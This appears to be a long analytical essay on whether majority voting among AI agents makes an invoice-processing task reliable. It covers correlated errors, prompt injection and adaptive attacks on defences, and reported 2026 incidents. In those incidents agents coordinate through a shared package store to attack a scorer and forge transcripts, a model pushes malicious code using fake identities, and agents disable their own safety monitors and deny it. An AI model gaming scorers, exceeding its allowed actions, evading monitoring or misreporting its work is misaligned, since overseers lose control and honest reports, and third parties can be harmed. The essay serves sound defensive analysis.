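*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority vote of fifteen models with the best of them on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

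The figures support a milder conclusion than the researchers' claim that majority voting doesn't help. The 15 models averaged about 74.6%, and the vote scored nearly ten percentage points higher, beating 11 of them. If the models had erred independently at their measured rates, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time and would have beaten Gemini easily. The vote therefore achieved about two fifths of the gain that independence would have given, close to the figure for the programming tasks. A company would gain from the vote unless it already knew which model was best, in which case it should use that model.

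Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is poor evidence for that, because if 15 people picked at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

A company might want to choose dissimilar models without first testing every combination. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from samples of ordinary text. They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' answers together. A large saving means the answers share patterns. The researchers adjusted this measure to reflect the order of the characters, not just how often each one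 occurred.

Pairs of models with less in common by this measure shared fewer errors on ten tests, even after the researchers allowed for ability and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing models with little in common by this measure might therefore reduce shared errors considerably, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

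### The floor under a common-cause error

A common-cause error is one that several replicas make together because they share a cause. Suppose a shared cause makes every replica wrong with probability c. Otherwise, each replica errs independently with probability e, and a majority of N replicas is wrong with probability M_N(e). The vote then fails with probability

$$c+(1-c)\,M_N(e)\ \ge\ c$$

If e is below one half, the company can bring M_N(e) as close to zero as it likes by adding replicas. Adding replicas does not change c, so no number of them can bring the failure rate below c.

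If c is 3% and e is 2%, a single agent is wrong on 4.94% of invoices. The table shows the expected number of failures in a batch of 1,000, and the number the company would predict if it knew only the 4.94% error rate and assumed independence.

| Replicas | Predicted failures, assuming independence | Expected failures with a 3% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 31.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 30.1 |
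| 9 | 0.03 | 30.0 |

With nine replicas, the company would expect about one failure in every 30 batches if it assumed independent errors, but it would actually get 30 failures in each batch. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first two extra replicas. The same floor on the error rate explains why the vote in *The Six Sigma Agent* barely improved between five agents and 13.

When replicas err in different ways, the vote may have no majority and the invoice may go unpaid. This is also a failure, so the lower bound on failures of either kind is still c.

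A shared cause can set a floor on a vote's failure rate even if it doesn't affect every possible replica. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a very large vote fails on the inputs that more than half of the population gets wrong, so the floor is the proportion of such inputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the geometric mistake affected 18 of 48 programs. It did a lot of harm to votes among three programs, but would have set no floor for large votes among programs drawn from the same population. If it had affected 30 programs, a larger vote would have been more likely to repeat it.

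Using different models can lower the floor on the error rate. Suppose three suppliers each offer a model that consistently misreads 3% of invoices and makes no other errors. A vote among three copies of one model would get 30 invoices wrong in a batch of 1,000. A vote among the three different models would fail on about 2.6 if their errors were independent, but on 30 again if all three misread the same invoices in the same way. If voting achieved 43% of the possible gain, as in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, it would fail on about 18. That percentage comes from programming contests and may not apply to invoices, so the company has to measure its own. It could also require more matching votes to allow for shared errors, but it would need the same measurement to choose the number.

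The measurement requires invoices whose correct account numbers the company already knows. Knight and Leveson pointed out that some earlier experiments had treated agreement between two programs as proof that both were right, so they could have missed errors the programs shared. The sample must also resemble the invoices that will arrive, because a new supplier whose bank uses an unfamiliar format could suddenly raise c.

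Ruling out a small shared error rate takes many checks. If replicas share an error on a proportion c of invoices, the chance of seeing no such error in n randomly chosen invoices is (1 − c)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/c. To be 95% confident that the shared error rate is below 3%, the company has to check about 100 invoices and find no shared errors. For a rate below 0.1% it needs about 3,000, and for one in a million about three million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that life-critical software requires failure rates so low that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. An invoice system can tolerate a higher rate, so a few thousand checked invoices may be enough.

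## Hostile inputs that reach every agent

A few thousand checked invoices show how often the agents misread ordinary invoices, but they provide almost no evidence about how the agents would handle an invoice written to mislead them.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens. That sequence includes the company's request, the printed invoice and the white text giving a new account ending in 74, and nothing forces the model to treat the white text as data. Every replica that reads the invoice also reads that text, so an injection acts like a common-cause error, except that a person designed the cause and can keep improving it.

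### Average inputs and chosen inputs

Let ε(x) be the probability that an agent errs on input x. A single error rate for ordinary work is an average of ε(x) over D, the mix of inputs that normally arrive:

$$\bar\varepsilon=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\varepsilon(x)]$$

An attacker chooses x, so the company should worry about the largest value instead:

$$\varepsilon_{\max}=\max_{x\in X}\varepsilon(x)$$

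Here X is the set of invoices that the attacker could send. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of ordinary invoices and obeys one planted text 90% of the time. One invoice containing that text in a batch of 1,000 raises the average error rate only to 0.19%.

No attacker can search all of X, so the rate an attacker actually achieves depends on how long and how cleverly the search runs.

If the attacker finds an input with ε(x) = 0.9, a majority of three independent copies is wrong 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong with probability

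$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.9)^j(0.1)^{5-j}\approx 99.1\%$$

Extra copies therefore make the attack more reliable. The wrong votes don't scatter as random slips might, because the attacker supplied the number.

Attackers can also try again. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If all the tries are against one randomly chosen company, the probability is lower when some companies are easier targets than others. In the extreme case, one company in 100 runs an agent that always obeys and the rest run agents that never do, so the attacker succeeds only 1% of the time, even with 100 tries. An attacker who sends the same invoice to 1,000 companies expects ten successes whether or not the companies differ in this way. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

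### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from extracting harmful answers. They adapted their attacks to each defence, and against most of the defences the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Many had seemed to bring the success rate close to zero when their designers tested them, mostly on fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence.

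The automated attackers repeatedly proposed a text, observed how the defended model responded, and used the result to improve the next proposal. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but this adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. The search also beat four separate detectors that screen text for attacks, three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

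A defence called MELON compares two runs of an agent, much as a vote compares replicas. One run uses the user's request, and the other uses a harmless request to summarise the data. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the data, so MELON flags an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without using information about how MELON works. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding text that made the agent act in only one run, which left no matching tool call for MELON to flag.

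On a selected subset of cases, human participants in a competition together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because more than 500 took part.

Unlike a fraudster who sends invoices, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Real attacks won't necessarily succeed 90% of the time, but the results do show that we can learn little about ε_max from a low success rate for old attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

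### Attacks that transfer between models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to misbehave, across 22 models. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour. On a selected subset, the attackers' success rate came close to 100% within ten attempts for most models.

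*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which attacks also had to stay hidden. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action related to its task and then give the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not clearly more robust.

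The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single attempts, because participants could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. But most attempts were drafts or failed ideas. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

For a voting system, the success rate of known attacks matters more than that of the average attempt. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded, but attacks that had succeeded once worked at least 50% of the time on average when rerun. Voting among copies offers little protection against attacks that reliable.

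Using different companies' models helps only if an attack on one fails on the others. Dziemian and colleagues tested this with 2,679 successful attacks. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample of 44 attacks is small, and some of this transfer may come from participants who adapted a successful attack to other models.

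Suppose the company's three replicas respond independently and run on models from three suppliers, one much more robust than the others. An attacker who practises on a weak model might find text that works on it 50% of the time and on each of the others 1% of the time. The vote then fails about 1% of the time. An attacker who practises on the robust model might find text that works on it 50% of the time and on each of the others 60% of the time. The vote then fails 60% of the time, so the company would have done better with the robust model alone, which fails 50% of the time.

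Similar attacks can also work on quite different tasks. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A collection of attacks can therefore be less varied than its size suggests. Zorz (2026) makes this point about companies' own tests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

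### Success rates by attacker and number of attempts

Newer models resist known attacks much better. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks from such competitions. The chance that at least one attack succeeded was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The chance after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

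Anthropic warns that a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports results for Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that learns to attack agents. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering. Probes are programs that check the result of each tool call for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

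| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

A better attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%. It also made Opus 5 look less robust than Fable 5.1, reversing the earlier ranking. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Even so, a company with only the earlier figures would have had no warning of the later ones.

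The result for Fable 5.1 partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content flags a request. This happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but a system that passes requests between models can be as vulnerable as the weakest model that handles them.

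Repeated attacks on one system are far from independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was operating a graphical interface, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. The likely reason is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

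The most optimistic figures come from agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Much of the progress comes from the safeguards around a model. VentureBeat reports that they cut the attack success rate in browser tests of the earlier Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.6% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 110 scenarios with them.

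Those safeguards combine probes on the incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. If each layer missed a random 10% of attacks, independently of the other, only 1% would get through. But an attacker can look for text that evades both layers, and Nasr and colleagues broke combinations of detectors this way. Anthropic developed its browser attacks on Opus 4.7 and then used them on the newer models, so a rate of zero shows that the safeguards stop those attacks, but attacks adapted to the safeguards might still succeed.

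### Giving each source its own reader

In the attacks so far, the planted text reaches every replica. If several documents give the account number and a separate agent reads each one, k poisoned documents can corrupt at most k votes. The Byzantine limit f then applies to the number of sources an attacker controls, however persuasive the text is.

Ordinary software can count the votes. If every reader of a clean document gives the right number, the right number wins whenever there are at least 2k + 1 documents, as with any trusted counter. But some honest readers may be wrong too. Suppose c of them give the right number, and w give the most common wrong one. The attacker can add k votes to the wrong number, so the right one is certain to win only if

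$$c>w+k$$

The company sees only the final count, in which any k votes could be corrupt. Each corrupt vote may have been switched from the runner-up to the winner, which changes the margin by two. The company can therefore be sure that the attacker didn't decide the result only if the winner leads by more than 2k votes. With seven documents, a result of five to two has a margin of three and is safe against one poisoned document, while six to one has a margin of five and is safe against two.

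Voting doesn't help if all five replicas read the same invoice, because one poisoned invoice corrupts every vote. The company would also have to use the contract, earlier invoices and the supplier's registration form. Even then, the attacker must not be able to reach more than k of these documents, where k is the number of corrupted documents the vote can tolerate. That is doubtful if they all came from one hacked email account. The vote would also reject a genuine change of bank account, since the older documents all show the previous number.

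Researchers have developed this idea for systems that search documents and have a model answer from what they find. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), the model reads each passage separately, and the system leaves out passages that would probably lead the model to answer "I don't know". In one version, the system generates the combined answer token by token and checks whether the most probable token leads the second most probable by more than a set threshold. If the probabilities are averages over m passages, k poisoned passages can change that lead by at most 2k/m, which is the same limit as for votes.

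Reading each document alone doesn't work if the answer depends on combining several. *PRA-RAG* (2026) deals with this by answering from every possible group of n documents out of K. If k of the documents are poisoned, the number of groups that contain at least one of them is

$$\binom{K}{n}-\binom{K-k}{n}$$

A guarantee requires these groups to be a minority. The table shows how quickly the margin shrinks as the groups get larger when there are ten documents.

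| Documents per group | Total groups | Affected by 1 poisoned document | Affected by 2 | Affected by 3 | Most poisoned documents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 17 | 24 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 36 | 64 | 85 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 126 | 196 | 231 | 0 |

*PRA-RAG* generates an answer from each group of documents and represents it as a point, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. It then selects the points nearest the centre. Ten documents read in pairs give 45 answers, and one poisoned document can affect at most nine of them. The method selects 32 answers, of which at least 23, more than half of all 45, are clean even if the attacker places all nine affected answers at the centre.

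"Clean" here means only that the attacker's text did not influence the answer, which can still be wrong because of a random error or a shared misreading.

### Preventing text from choosing actions

Often there is only one source, and the agent has to read it. The company can still limit what the text can make the agent do. Programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into forms, and they responded by sending commands and user data to the database separately.

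CaMeL, a 2025 design, does something similar for agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan, but doesn't read untrusted documents. A quarantined model reads the documents, but can't use tools. The plan is a short Python program. A special interpreter runs it, records where every piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy before allowing it.

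For the invoice task, the plan might be to open each file, ask the quarantined model for the account number, and enter the answer in the payments system. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to email the company's supplier list to a stranger. The quarantined model may accept the instruction, but it cannot send email, and the plan has no step that does. If a plan includes sending an email, the policy can block an address that came from an invoice.

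According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also reports much better security on AgentDojo than with earlier defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". According to the paper, this loss of utility should shrink as models improve at programming and planning.

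Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked almost perfect on AgentDojo, so CaMeL's test results alone would not be convincing. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. However much an attacker improves the text, it can't give the quarantined model a tool it doesn't have. The protection does depend on the interpreter having no defects and on the policy covering every dangerous flow of data.

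Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent somewhat less useful. A user may want the agent to follow the instructions in an email, but the plan can't include steps that appear only in that email. The designer then has to restrict the task, have the user approve the new steps, or give up some protection by letting the email influence the plan.

The separation of instructions and data can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a case in which an email agent's privileged model reads injected text directly, which lets the attacker change the model's plan and extract private information. Keeping instructions and data apart within each agent doesn't help if one agent's data arrives as another agent's instructions. Agents therefore have to pass along a record of where text came from with the text itself.

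In the invoice task, the company can further restrict the quarantined model's output to eight digits, which leaves no room for an instruction to another agent. The white text can still make that model return the number ending in 74. The program then enters that number in the payments system as planned, because account numbers are supposed to come from invoices.

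## Agents that deviate in pursuit of a goal

An agent can enter a false account number even when no attacker has planted text. The agent that invented an ending for a blurry scan did so because only completed records count towards its score. Such goal-directed deviation doesn't require a strange or hostile aim, because a task includes limits as well as a result, and an agent can break the limits while pursuing the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given (AISI, 2026). An agent that makes up endings breaks those limits to raise its score.

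The misread bank format is just as consistent but depends only on the invoice. A goal-directed error can depend on anything the agent knows, such as whether an honest method works or whether anybody reads the log. Anthropic describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib to coerce him into reversing his rejection of its code. A test in which the maintainer accepts all the code would not reveal this behaviour. A goal-directed error can also look random in the measurements of Hägele and colleagues. If an agent invents endings only in the half of runs whose logs nobody reads, half of its measured error comes from variance.

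The agent may also hide what it did, or spread it over several steps that each look harmless. It might crop the scan, save the cropped copy over the original, and then enter an invented ending. Cropping and saving each look routine, but afterwards nobody can show that the ending was missing. An error rate per step is therefore of little use for assessing such an agent.

### What the Byzantine bound covers

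The Byzantine model covers a replica that pursues its own aim, however cleverly, but only while no more than f replicas are faulty. Copies of one AI model may all have the same aim, so more than f replicas could deviate together.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a supplier's model has learned to invent endings. If the company runs three copies of one model, there is a 2% chance that all three invent endings, and the guarantee for f = 1 no longer applies. If the company uses models from three suppliers and each learns this behavior independently, the chance that at least two have learned it is about 0.12%. The models may not be independent, because every supplier trains its models to complete tasks.

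Even if all three replicas invent endings, the vote accepts a false number only when at least two of them match. If each replica chooses its two digits at random, this happens about 3% of the time. If none match, there is no majority and the invoice goes to a person. Matches could be far more common if the replicas all picked an obvious ending, such as 00, or found a way to communicate. Real agents need some such means of coordinating, which the Byzantine model leaves out by assuming that faulty replicas coordinate perfectly.

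### Agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

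Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

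The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board, more than any majority vote can tolerate. They were a small share of all the agents OpenAI launched, so three agents picked at random would rarely have included two attackers. But replicas that vote on an invoice are not a random sample, because they all face the same blurry scan, much as many of the agents on the board faced impossible tasks.

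The incident suggests that a shared problem and channel can be enough for agents to coordinate. It doesn't show that copies of one model coordinate more easily, because the agents ran on several different models. The exact counts are uncertain because METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case from the same month. An agent working on a hacking challenge posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. Starting replicas separately therefore doesn't isolate them if they can all write to the same website.

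### Faults that follow an interest

Some fault models include participants that break the rules only when they gain by it. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues introduced one in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), where BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when this is against their interests, while rational ones deviate if another option serves them better.

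"BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services" describes a backup service whose users store each other's files. Each user would prefer to have its own files stored without storing anyone else's. The protocol punishes provable cheating and arranges the remaining choices so that cheating doesn't save effort. With n participants, it tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine ones, even if all the others are rational. Tolerating one Byzantine participant therefore requires five participants, compared with four if the rest are honest. But the designer has to know what the rational participants want, and the model assumes that they don't collude.

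Abraham, Dolev and colleagues allowed for collusion in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). In what they call a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, no group of up to k participants can gain by breaking the rules together, even if t others behave arbitrarily. Those t others also can't make the rest worse off. This work and a 2008 sequel ask when participants can replace a trusted mediator, which collects everyone's reports and tells them what to do, simply by exchanging messages. They can always do so if

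$$n>3k+3t$$

whatever the participants want. If their interests are known and the others have a way to punish a group that deviates, a smaller number is enough:

$$n>2k+3t$$

With two colluding agents and one Byzantine agent, the first of these conditions requires ten participants and the second requires eight. The ordinary Byzantine bound for three faulty agents, 3f + 1, is also ten. Treating agents as rational therefore saves replicas only if the designer knows their goals and can punish them.

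The company's vote-counting program is already a trusted mediator, but the agents must still have a reason to report honestly to it. Suppose an agent gains one point for each completed record and nothing for one marked unreadable. The company checks a random fraction q of the completed records, and replaces the point with a penalty of L points if the ending is invented. On average, inventing an ending earns

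$$(1-q)-qL$$

This is negative if q is greater than 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 19 points, checking just over 5% of records is enough. The company could instead award a point for "unreadable" too, but an agent might then mark readable invoices as unreadable to save effort.

The calculation assumes that the agent cares about its points in the way the company intended. The agent may not, because nobody writes a model's aims into it directly, and even an agent that does care about points may attack the check. The agents on ExploitGym soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its code improperly. Many then looked for ways to forge or erase transcripts. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

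If an invoice agent can fool half of the checks, the company has to check 10% of records instead of 5%. If it can fool every check, no amount of checking removes its incentive to deviate.

### A hacking test and its replays

In the AISI incident, seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these came from nine of its 43 runs.

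In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment just before the model submitted the code. When the transcript grows too long, the harness has the model write a summary and continue from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

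With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25. Information about harm changed the model's answers, but its behaviour changed mostly in response to a direct prohibition. A company therefore learns little about how its invoice agents will behave by asking them whether inventing an account number would be wrong.

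Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Confusion, misread instructions or motive

Mythos 5 may have been confused, but it also broke the rules in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. In other runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told it to avoid contacting people on the internet. Hacking challenges normally take place on simulated networks, and AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

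Confusion is a better explanation for four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the search may have missed some cases.

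The replays of Mythos 5 are harder to explain this way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also keep such files. Its reasoning was sometimes circular: a proper test would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The researchers saw no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and call the pattern "motivated reasoning" in favour of completing the task.

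Random confusion would probably produce mistakes in both directions, but a habit could produce them all in one. A model that has practised mostly in simulations might assume, without any motive, that everything is simulated. That habit doesn't explain why the model continued after additions that led it to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Inattention might explain it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm, and a direct question may have drawn the model's attention to something it ignored while working. The researchers describe their evidence about the cause as relatively indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

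OpenAI faced a similar question in October 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Its instructions prohibited it from sending messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not removed the monitor.

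OpenAI has not decided whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. It also raised the possibility of benign over-persistence, according to ABC News. An agent told not to send messages could reasonably, if carelessly, conclude that it should silence anything that sends them. Such an agent would silence harmless notifications as readily as security alerts, whereas one that wanted to avoid monitoring would mainly switch off the alerts. The false denial is harder to attribute to an instruction, though an agent that had lost track of what it copied might also make it. Two cases are too few to determine which explanation is correct.

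The reason an agent deviates makes no difference to a vote, but it matters when deciding what to fix. Better information should correct a confused agent, and a reminder may correct an inattentive one. But an agent trying to complete every record may look for another method if one is blocked.

It also affects how far the company can trust a test. A confused agent should err as often in a realistic test as it does at work, but an agent that hides its conduct may behave well only in the test.

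### What a clean test record shows

As with shared errors, if an agent never misbehaves in N independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/N. After 300 clean trials, this limit is about 1%, but it applies only to situations like those in the trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, running each one several times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined the reasons it gave when it did not.

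| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
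| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

If all the runs were independent, the upper limit would be 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But each model was given the same 100 challenges several times. If a model always behaved the same way on a given challenge, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3% for both models.

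GPT-5.5's clean record is not very reassuring, because it stopped mainly due to practical obstacles, which might not stop a more capable model or one with an easier target. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs hit the transcript length limit before finishing.

The newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

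The effect of such awareness on the guarantee can be large. Suppose an agent recognises a proportion a of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves with probability p the rest of the time. After N clean trials, the upper limit on p is about

$$\frac{3}{(1-a)N}$$

After 300 trials without a deviation, the upper limit on how often the agent deviates when it doesn't suspect a test is 1% if it recognises none of the trials as tests, and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises 99%, the limit is about 100%, so the trials provide practically no evidence about that rate.

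Testers can't measure a with much confidence. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had believed that real people were at risk, but the attacks were outside its task either way.

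These problems affect any test that finds no misbehavior. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four models. This is evidence against frequent sabotage in situations like those tested, but it doesn't rule out sabotage in other situations. AISI said in 2025 that it is much harder to determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance than to measure what it can do.

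Ordinary use can reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model designed for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model.

The invoice company could check records from real work instead of relying only on tests. If it chooses 300 finished records at random and finds no invented endings, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the records in that period contain one. The agent can't behave better on the chosen records, because the company chooses them after the work is done. But the company needs the original scans, kept where the agent can't alter them. The result also applies only to the conditions of that period, so it doesn't rule out that the agent would start inventing endings if the company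 changed how it scores the agent's work.

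## Establishing correctness by voting and by checking

Agents that follow a voting protocol exactly can still approve a wrong action. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a request to let a software account change a company's live systems. Several agents examine the same request, policy and evidence. Each signs its vote, votes only once and answers in time, and enough approve for the request to pass. But granting it gives the account access across a boundary meant to keep two systems apart.

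He and Yu call such agents honest because they follow the protocol, whether or not their judgement is right. In their model, somebody proposes one action, and the agents endorse it, reject it or abstain. At the invoice company, one agent could read the account number and ten others could review the record. The payment goes ahead if q agents endorse the record, where q is the quorum.

### Why votes alone are not enough

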